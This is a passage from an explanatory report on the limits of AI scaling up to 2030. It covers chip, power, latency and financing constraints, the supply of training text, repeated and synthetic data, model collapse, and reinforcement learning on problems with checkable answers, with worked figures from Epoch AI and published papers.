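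The study estimated that the training run would need almost 20 million H100 chips. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 20 million of them would finish the run in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. If one company can get at most a fifth of the supply, chipmakers would have to supply about 100 million in total. Forecasters expected Nvidia to ship at most 2 million in 2024.

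The main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Making the silicon was less of a constraint, because those 2 million chips would use only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year as suppliers expanded memory and packaging capacity. In its central projection, a single run in 2030 could use 100 million H100-equivalents, more than enough.

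Latency sets a limit that extra chips can't remove. Training software passes each batch of data through every layer of the network and back, then updates the parameters before starting the next batch. Epoch AI put the minimum time at about 120 microseconds per layer for each batch. A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of 60 million tokens, needs about 230 million batches. A nine-month run leaves a tenth of a second for each, enough for about 850 layers. Epoch AI assumed that depth grows with the cube root of model size, which makes this about the largest model that can be trained in nine months, at 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays between servers and uncertainty about batch size widen the estimate to the range in the table.

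| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Train across several sites |
| Power across the US | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Build gas and solar plants |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Expand packaging and memory; take more of TSMC's output |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Use images and video; generate data with models |
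| Latency | About 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Larger batches, fewer layers, better networks |

Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible, with power as the tightest limit and chips next. The low ends of the power, chip and data ranges are all below that figure, so the study doesn't rule out an earlier slowdown. It also didn't settle whether anyone would pay for that much compute. The ten-year figure of 10³³ FLOP is above the top of every range. Power and chip supply can keep growing after 2030, but the latency limit will rise only if engineers change how they build networks or train models.

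### How the build-out compares so far

Growing fourfold a year for two years from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives 8 × 10²⁶, close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the largest training run would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the summer of 2030. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023.

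Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measured the total stock of chips rather than new additions, and found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If new additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to that rate too.

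The largest single sites have grown faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, though with so few data points the yearly growth could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. The site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is a recent record-holder. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, uses about 1.1 GW and cost about $35 billion. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents that summer and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more were due around the end of 2027. If the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it could reach 20 million by the middle of 2029.

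Power has been less of an obstacle than the 2024 study expected. AI chips worldwide needed over 10 GW in January 2026, according to Epoch AI data reported by The Decoder. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the industry, expects companies to add 50 GW of data centres in 2027. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, base this forecast partly on 24 GW at 40 campuses where construction is well advanced. The investor Brad Gerstner said his hunch was that only about 25 GW would be built. Even 25 GW worldwide in one year would be half of what the 2024 study expected US data centres to add in six years.

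Ontiveros and his co-authors think memory and processors may become the main shortage in 2027 and 2028, which would reverse the study's order. TSMC also has less room than before to shift production to AI chips, which now bring in around a third of its revenue, according to *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026). Switching production lines from phones and other products could therefore roughly triple its AI output by value, and further growth needs new factories.

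### What better hardware has yielded

Chips can calculate faster if they store each number in fewer bits. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, but they are less precise. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. Each halving is a one-off gain, and few remain below 8 bits. The gains also arrive slowly. Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to come into wide use.

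The second direction is custom chips, such as the TPUs Google designs with the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The number of chips rose by about 65% in one quarter, and their total computing power doubled because the newer ones are faster. Nvidia still accounts for over 60% of AI computing power, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data. Custom chips make buyers less dependent on Nvidia, but they compete with Nvidia's chips for the same kinds of factory capacity and memory.

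Faster connections between chips matter more as clusters grow. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that one step of a layer's calculation takes at least 14 microseconds when split across the chips in one server, and about 50 microseconds when split across 16 servers. Putting more chips in each server avoids some of this delay. For Llama 3.1, Meta rewrote the software that passes data between chips and said this saved tens of microseconds at a time.

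The benefit of better memory and networking is clearest when people use models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

Training across several sites eases the power limit, but the sites have to exchange an adjustment for every parameter, and the volume of data is a bigger obstacle than the distance. Epoch AI considered sites on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, where distance alone means that exchanging an update takes about 110 milliseconds. That allows 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Once the volume of data is included, each exchange takes about five seconds for a 16-trillion-parameter model using a single top switch from 2024, which caps the run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Adding switches and fibre would raise the cap to at least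 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and cost little compared with the chips. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, but linking whole campuses was still uncommon in mid-2026, and Epoch AI knew of it only at smaller scales than the leading runs.

The 2025 report cites a theoretical analysis that found chips could improve at least another fiftyfold. At the recent rate of about 1.3-fold a year in performance per dollar, that would take 15 years. But gains of 30% a year can't sustain fourfold annual growth, so most of that growth has to come from buying more chips.

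### Who pays

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle do much of the buying. Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before any investment, around the third quarter of 2026.

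Free cash flow is the operating cash flow left after capital spending. Amazon's fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier. By October, spending on the AI build-out had turned free cash flow negative at Alphabet and Meta, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The companies have turned to debt, new shares and large leases (FactSet, 2026), and Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares.

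That worries financial regulators. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker funds its own customers. A fall in AI demand then hurts both the lender and the borrower.

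Growth in AI spending could slow without a crash. If spending of $730 billion grew by 70% a year until 2030, it would reach about $6 trillion, a tenth of what all the world's workers earn in a year. Cash flow growing at 23% couldn't cover that, so either AI has to bring in far more money or spending has to grow more slowly.

Those who expect growth to continue reply that AI is bringing in far more money. Epoch AI's 2025 report found that leading developers' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year and was on course to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Since then it has grown at least that fast. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute has also risen, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion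 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures. There is also little sign of idle chips. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Revenue of $100 billion can't be compared directly with capital spending of $730 billion, because the two figures don't cover the same chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A quarter of $730 billion is about $180 billion, which revenue would pass early in 2027 if it tripled every year. This comparison is rough, since revenue also has to cover salaries and electricity, and the chips last for several years. It suggests that revenue has kept up well enough to justify the present level of spending, but it doesn't show that revenue can support another four years of 70% growth in that spending.

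Strong demand could also shift chips from training models to running them. The 2025 report argues that companies will keep the two in rough balance, because a better-trained model needs less compute to give an equally good answer. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to run a model and 1 to train it. If ten times the training cuts the compute needed to run the model tenfold, the company can get the same results with 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101.

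### Growth after 2030

Even with plenty of money, the largest training run can't keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips. The 2025 report estimated that a leading run used about 2.5% of installed AI capacity. If runs grow fourfold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, that share rises 1.6-fold a year. In about 2030 it would reach 26%, Epoch AI's central estimate of the largest share that one company could put into a single run. After that, the largest run could grow only about as fast as the stock of chips.

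If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will increase about 100-fold in five years, compared with 1,000-fold if it grows fourfold a year. According to the published Chinchilla constants, the slower growth would remove about half of the reducible loss instead of about two-thirds. Larger runs could therefore still bring substantial gains in the early 2030s despite the slowdown. If the number of chips also stopped growing and only their speed improved, at Epoch AI's figure of 44% a year, compute would grow about sixfold in five years.

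Growth could also stay fast if AI made the economy much larger. The 2024 study notes that in standard economic models, the economy grows at least ten times as fast once AI replaces most or all human labour. Investors could then afford clusters worth trillions of dollars, although transmission lines and chip factories would still take years to build.

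## Will training data run out, and can models learn from data they generate?

A developer with enough chips, power and money is still limited by the supply of text. Self-supervised learning needs no labels, so a model can train on any text. A 20-token sentence, for example, gives it 19 predictions to practise on, one for every token after the first.

That limit gets closer as training runs grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal amount of data rises with the square root of compute. A run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra, would use about 56 trillion tokens. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would use about 820 trillion. The web adds text at a roughly constant rate, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), while compute grows exponentially.

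### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimated the stock of public human text from the size of Google's index. The index covers about 250 billion pages, an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. With the uncertainty in each number included, the median estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

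A lot of that text is too poor to be worth using. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use 10–40% of it. They then multiplied by three to five because a developer can train on the same text several times. Using values within those ranges, 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 is about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the same work, puts this effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

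If training sets kept growing about 2.4-fold a year, they would match the stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), most likely in 2028, when a training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers often train smaller models on more data to save running costs, which would bring the date forward by a year or more. But if training compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, it wouldn't reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP until mid-2029. The 2022 version of the forecast had high-quality text running out by 2024. The date moved back after researchers found that well-filtered web pages can work better than curated books and papers, and that some repetition does little harm.

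The leading companies keep the size of their best models' training sets secret, but many developers of open-weight models publish the size of theirs. The figures up to February 2026 in this table come from *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list on NVIDIA researcher Eric Tramel's website. The last two come from the developers' own reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Synthetic tokens |
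|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | None |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion | Not listed |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | Not listed |
| Trinity Large | 2025 | 17 trillion | Over 8 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | Not listed |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Over 32 trillion | Not listed |
| K2-Horizon (four of six models) | 2026 | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion |

If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from 40 trillion tokens in April 2025, they would have exceeded 100 trillion by mid-2026. Published training sets have instead stayed around 20–40 trillion tokens, and a growing share of their data is synthetic, meaning a model wrote it.

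Yang Hongxia, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thinks the public web is already used up. In September 2026 she said people talk less about scaling laws because there is no more public data to crawl, according to *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. She had a reason to stress the shortage, since her talk promoted merging many models trained on private data as an alternative. But her view is closer to the estimate of 300 trillion tokens than it looks, because without the allowance for repetition the usable stock is only about 100 trillion, and much of that is hard to collect. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, puts the usable part of Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open datasets, at about 15 trillion tokens.

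Running out of text wouldn't stop progress at once, since developers could still enlarge their models. With the published Chinchilla constants and 300 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.036, so the loss would approach 1.73 as the model grew, compared with 1.81 for the run of 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier worked example. Epoch AI estimates that enlarging the model alone could bring gains equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in compute before they level off.

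### Repeating the same text

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out what further epochs are worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. They fitted a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good:

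D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) are worth 3.7U tokens of fresh text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.5U. No number of epochs is worth more than 16U. The formula overestimates the value of training for many epochs, because in some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through.

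Later experiments were less favourable to repeating data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared every repeated run with runs on fresh data, mostly using models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in runs with 300. By the 2023 formula, repeated tokens are still worth 63% of fresh ones after 16 epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text did worse than the single pass, which the 2023 formula doesn't allow for.

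The best number of epochs also depends on model size. When Chai and Xiong kept the text fixed, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the text grew along with the model. Yan (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, reached a similar conclusion about dataset size by analyzing a simpler kind of model mathematically. These results suggest that a developer who has used all the available text can usefully repeat it fewer times as the model grows. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, so each part sees fewer distinct tokens. Tramel reports that practitioners find repetition particularly harmful to such models after about two epochs.

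Developers can repeat small specialised collections more times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that they can reuse scarce text 15 to 20 times if they mix it with plenty of general text. But repetition can still harm the rest of the model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* found that repeating a moderately sized subset many times does more damage than repeating a small one many times or a large one a few times.

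If training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much fresh text, repetition allows about a year and a half of growth at 2.4-fold a year. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes that gain.

### Pseudo-labels and Noisy Student

Self-training began as a way to cope with a shortage of labelled data. In *Pseudo-Label* (2013), Dong-Hyun Lee trained a network on a few labelled images, used it to predict the classes of many unlabelled ones, and then trained it on those predictions as if they were correct. With only 100 labelled handwritten digits, this cut the error rate from about 22% to 16%. The predictions can help because images of the same class tend to resemble each other. Training the network to assign every image confidently to one class pushes the boundaries between classes into regions with few images.

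Qizhe Xie, Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues used the idea on a much larger scale in *Self-Training With Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification* (2020). They trained a teacher network on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs and used it to label photographs from an unlabelled collection of 300 million. They kept the ones the teacher was fairly confident about and evened out the number per class, then trained a larger student network on both sets. To make the student's task harder, they distorted its pictures and randomly switched off parts of its network, whereas the teacher had labelled clean pictures with its whole network. The student then became the teacher and labelled the photographs again for a new student.

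The noise lets a student become more accurate than its teacher. If the teacher labels a clear photograph "swan" and the student has to give the same answer for a cropped, discoloured copy, the student must learn features of swans that are still visible in the altered copy. ImageNet accuracy reached 87.6% after the first round, 88.1% after the second and 88.4% after the third, compared with 85.5% for the same large network trained on the labelled photographs alone. On a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers mislabel them, accuracy rose to 83.7% from a previous best of 61.0%.

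The gains shrank with each round. The method also relied on 300 million real photographs, and the teacher model supplied only the labels. When a language model writes its own training text, it supplies all of the data, so it is unclear where any new information would come from.

### Distillation and synthetic text

Model-generated training data often comes from a stronger model. In distillation, a student model, usually a smaller one, learns from a teacher's outputs. The teacher's probabilities can be more informative than the correct answer alone. If a teacher gives "Brussels" 0.5 and "bean" 0.2 in "I like ___ sprouts", a student learns from one sentence that both words fit. Developers who can't see the probabilities use the teacher's written answers instead. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 written answers, most of them worked solutions. A 32-billion-parameter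 model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the same base model scored 47.0% after practising on problems directly.

Distillation is a cheap way to catch up with a better model, but the better model has to exist first. A developer at the frontier can still distil several of its own models into one, or distil a model into a new one with the same architecture. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports gains from both methods when the supply of text is fixed and compute is plentiful.

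Most synthetic pretraining text starts from real documents. A model might rewrite a rambling forum post as a textbook passage or as questions and answers. In the largest controlled comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and models trained on model-written textbooks did worse on many subjects. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better text.

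Rewriting adds few facts to a document, but it can improve training, partly by making poor text usable. *From Data to Device* (2026), a German project, used a model to rewrite 84 billion tokens that a filter had rated educationally weak. A 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on text that was good to begin with. Rewriting also gives a model the same facts in different words, which makes memorising the wording less useful. In Moonshot AI's test for *Kimi K2* (2025), ten epochs of the original text gave 23.8% accuracy on a set of factual questions, ten epochs of one rewritten version gave 27.4%, and a single epoch of ten different rewritten versions gave 28.9%.

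Rewriting existing text stretches a limited supply of training data further than repeating it does. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model on at most 1.2 billion tokens of real text. Repeating that text helped at most as much as adding about 7.9 billion fresh tokens. With text generated by a method called RePro, that limit rose to 17.9 billion, though the average score on nine tests rose only from 47.3% to 49.1%.

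Generating training text takes a modest amount of compute. Tramel describes a 2025 project, BeyondWeb, in which an 8-billion-parameter model needed 23 billion tokens to match the accuracy it reached with 180 billion tokens from an older web dataset. The total compute, including the compute for writing the new text, was 14–17% of the original. Part of that gain may come from better source documents, since the older dataset is a weak baseline. Tramel works on synthetic data at NVIDIA, which stands to gain from a method that uses more chips.

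In *It's All Training* (2026), the French company Pleias and several universities tested whether a model can do without real text altogether. They turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, then trained one 600-million-parameter model on this text and two identical ones on real text, with the same compute. The model trained on synthetic text scored 16–17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11–14 points higher on open-ended ones. Qwen3-0.6B scored only 4.7 points higher than the synthetic-text model on multiple choice, although it was trained on 36 trillion tokens and the synthetic-text model on about 160 billion.

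Meta measured how well models predict text, while Pleias measured how well they answer questions, which is the kind of text its synthetic data contains. This difference helps explain why the Pleias result seems to contradict Meta's finding that training on rewritten text alone is no faster. The Pleias models also did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge. And they depend indirectly on more web text than the 58,698 articles, because the models that wrote their training text had learned from the web.

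The largest openly documented attempt is *K2-Horizon*, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. Its 10 trillion synthetic tokens include reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks. The team found variety hardest to maintain at that scale. To increase it, they combined independent features of a prompt at random, which gave 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone. Because repetitive text compresses easily, they also checked that the results were about as hard to compress as natural text. The largest model came first or second among comparable open-weight models on most coding and agent benchmarks. So a training set that is nearly half synthetic can produce a competitive model, although we can't tell from those scores how much the synthetic half contributed.

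### Model collapse

The best-known objection is that errors build up when models are trained on data that models generated. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned a new copy of the original model on that, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real text worse and produced more and more nonsense. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round, performance declined much less.

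A simple example shows the mechanism. Suppose people's heights have a mean of 170 cm and a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first model is the mean and variance of ten people's heights. The second is the mean and variance of ten heights drawn at random from the first, and so on. On average, the variance of ten heights around their own mean is nine-tenths of the variance of the population they came from, because the heights lie closer to their own mean than to the population's. The expected variance therefore falls from 100 to 90, 81 and 73. After 20 generations it is 12, which is a standard deviation of 3.5 cm, and there are almost no two-metre people left.

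With 10,000 heights per generation, the variance would take nearly 7,000 generations to halve, so this effect alone is no danger to a dataset of trillions of tokens. Rare things are lost more easily. A phrase that occurs once in a dataset has a 37% chance of being missing from a random sample of the same size, and it can't return once it's lost. Developers also often set models to favour likely words, which speeds up the narrowing.

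Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the experiment had discarded the real data unnecessarily. They trained generations of small language models on children's stories. The loss rose when each generation's text replaced the previous training data, but not when it was added to the real stories and all the earlier synthetic ones. They found the same difference with models that generate faces and molecules.

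A proof for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship, shows that error stays bounded if each new batch of synthetic data is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Suppose training on a new batch alone adds one unit of squared error. If each batch replaces the last, the error after ten rounds is 10. If the batches accumulate, the tenth is only a tenth of the data, so it shifts the fit by a tenth as much and adds a hundredth of a unit of squared error. The total after ten rounds is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55, and it stays below 1.65 however many rounds follow.

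Model collapse isn't inevitable, but synthetic data can still do harm. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues calculated that, in a regression setting, a larger training set can stop improving the model if even 1% of the data is synthetic and flawed. Their calculation assumes that nobody removes the flawed examples. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), some of the same researchers found that selecting the better examples prevents the damage, even when the selection is imperfect. If 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and a checker passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones remain, so about 82% of the new training set is right. In mathematics and programming, software can often check answers almost perfectly.

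The K2-Horizon team decided against checking most of its synthetic text. It reasoned that a document is thousands of separate predictions, so an error like "2 + 2 = 5" spoils one token and leaves the rest useful. That argument is good for random errors but weaker for a mistake the generator makes every time, because the student model can then learn the right answer only from the real half of its training data.

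Training practice in 2025 and 2026 is much closer to the experiment that added generated data to real data than to the one that replaced real data with generated data. Developers keep their real text, and each document a model rewrites starts from something a person wrote. The remaining danger comes from the web, where model-written pages are unlabeled and nobody controls what share of the text they make up.

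### Images, video and sensor data

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images were equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its roughly 1.4 million years of video to 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. They still concluded that images and video wouldn't prevent a data shortage. Epoch AI thought images, video and audio might triple the data available by 2030. Three times the data supports about nine times the compute, which would be reached in about a year and a half if compute grew fourfold each year.

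It is unclear whether a second of video is worth 30 tokens of text, since much video is redundant and little of it teaches law or programming. Developers do use visual data at scale. For example, Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text. So far, the clearest benefit is that models can work with pictures. There is less evidence that training on pictures makes them better at text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which training on one kind of data improved performance on others when the kinds were mixed evenly. Some researchers expect more from models that learn to predict video itself.

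Scientific instruments produce far more data than people write, and according to Epoch AI, specialised systems make the best available predictions in weather forecasting and parts of biology. Those gains have stayed within their fields, and nobody has shown that telescope images or genome sequences improve a language model. Robotics has far less data. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled recordings from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions and still had only about a million attempts at tasks. A model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often than laboratories' own methods where those laboratories had little data.

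Private text is the other large reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using this text would violate people's privacy, and competing companies hold it. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models were reportedly already producing half that many words in 2024.

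## How far can models improve by practising on problems with checkable answers?

A reliable checker lets a model learn from its own output without learning its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems in mathematics, programming and similar fields, software marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Since late 2024 this has been one of the main ways companies improve their models. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do after pretraining.

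### One step of training

DeepSeek published an unusually full account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each training step, its model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. Software compared the final answers with the known ones, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and gave each attempt a reward. It then calculated each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the others at the same question:

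A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts at the question, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

Suppose a model attempts the earlier sprouts problem four times and answers 48, 14, 42 and 56. The right answer is 48, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The first attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the first solution more probable and every token of the others less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

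If three of the four attempts had been right, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success gets more weight than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Practice therefore works best on problems the model sometimes solves.

The method also limits how much the model can change at once. An attempt stops affecting training once the probabilities of its tokens have moved too far from what they were when the model wrote it. A small penalty discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

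Training assigns the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If a solution contains an error in the third line and a correction in the ninth, and reaches the right answer, training makes both the error and the correction more likely. Over many attempts the correction gains more, because solutions with uncorrected errors usually fail. A model can therefore learn to check its work without being directly rewarded for checking.

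### From self-play to R1-Zero

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) shows how far practice can take a system with a perfect checker. It began with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and played at random. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and a search explored what could follow from them. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game, which improved the next search. After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading program, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest.

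Self-play also gave AlphaZero practice at the right level, because its opponent was always as strong as it was. A language model has no such opponent, and it can't start from random output because a random string of words almost never solves an equation.

STaR (2022), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, started instead from a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to right answers, then repeated the process. When the model failed a question, they gave it the answer and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. The model reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60% for the same model fine-tuned on the answers alone. STaR learned only from successful attempts, whereas DeepSeek's method also makes unsuccessful ones less likely.

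DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying its method to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, well above the average human competitor's score. Its solutions also grew longer, because longer reasoning more often led to a right answer. It began to reconsider its steps and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

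R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward lowered performance slightly, so the reasoning that worked best for getting answers right was a little different from the reasoning that people could most easily follow.

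### Longer reasoning at answer time

A developer can also use more compute without changing the model, by having it write longer answers. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP for an answer of 100 tokens and 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for one of 10,000.

A model can use the extra tokens for one long attempt or several separate ones. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME problem 16 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. This voting needs no checker, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong.

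Training and answer-time reasoning reinforce each other, because practice teaches a model to make good use of a long answer. In its o3 announcement, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had used about ten times more compute than before for both reinforcement learning and answer-time reasoning, and that performance was still clearly improving. The model did better than the earlier o1 at the same cost and speed, so longer answers can't explain the whole improvement. It did better still when given more time. A company pays for training once, but it pays for long reasoning with every question.

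### How much recent progress came from practice?

OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, against 127 for GPT-4o, at almost the same pretraining loss. On Epoch AI's public version, the gap is 18 points rather than 22. Anthropic's Sonnet models also improved at an unchanged loss. According to 机器之心, the score rose about 3 points from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 and about 8 from 3.6 to 3.7, the first of the three that could reason at length before answering. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss indicates the least it can do but not the most (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

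These comparisons hold pretraining roughly constant, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. o3 also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o, and OpenAI trained it to use tools such as a web browser. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a closer match, because they share a base model and came out less than a month apart. They score 133.1 and 139.7 on the public index. This gain is smaller than o3's and came from an early and fairly short training run. It still includes the benefit of longer answers.

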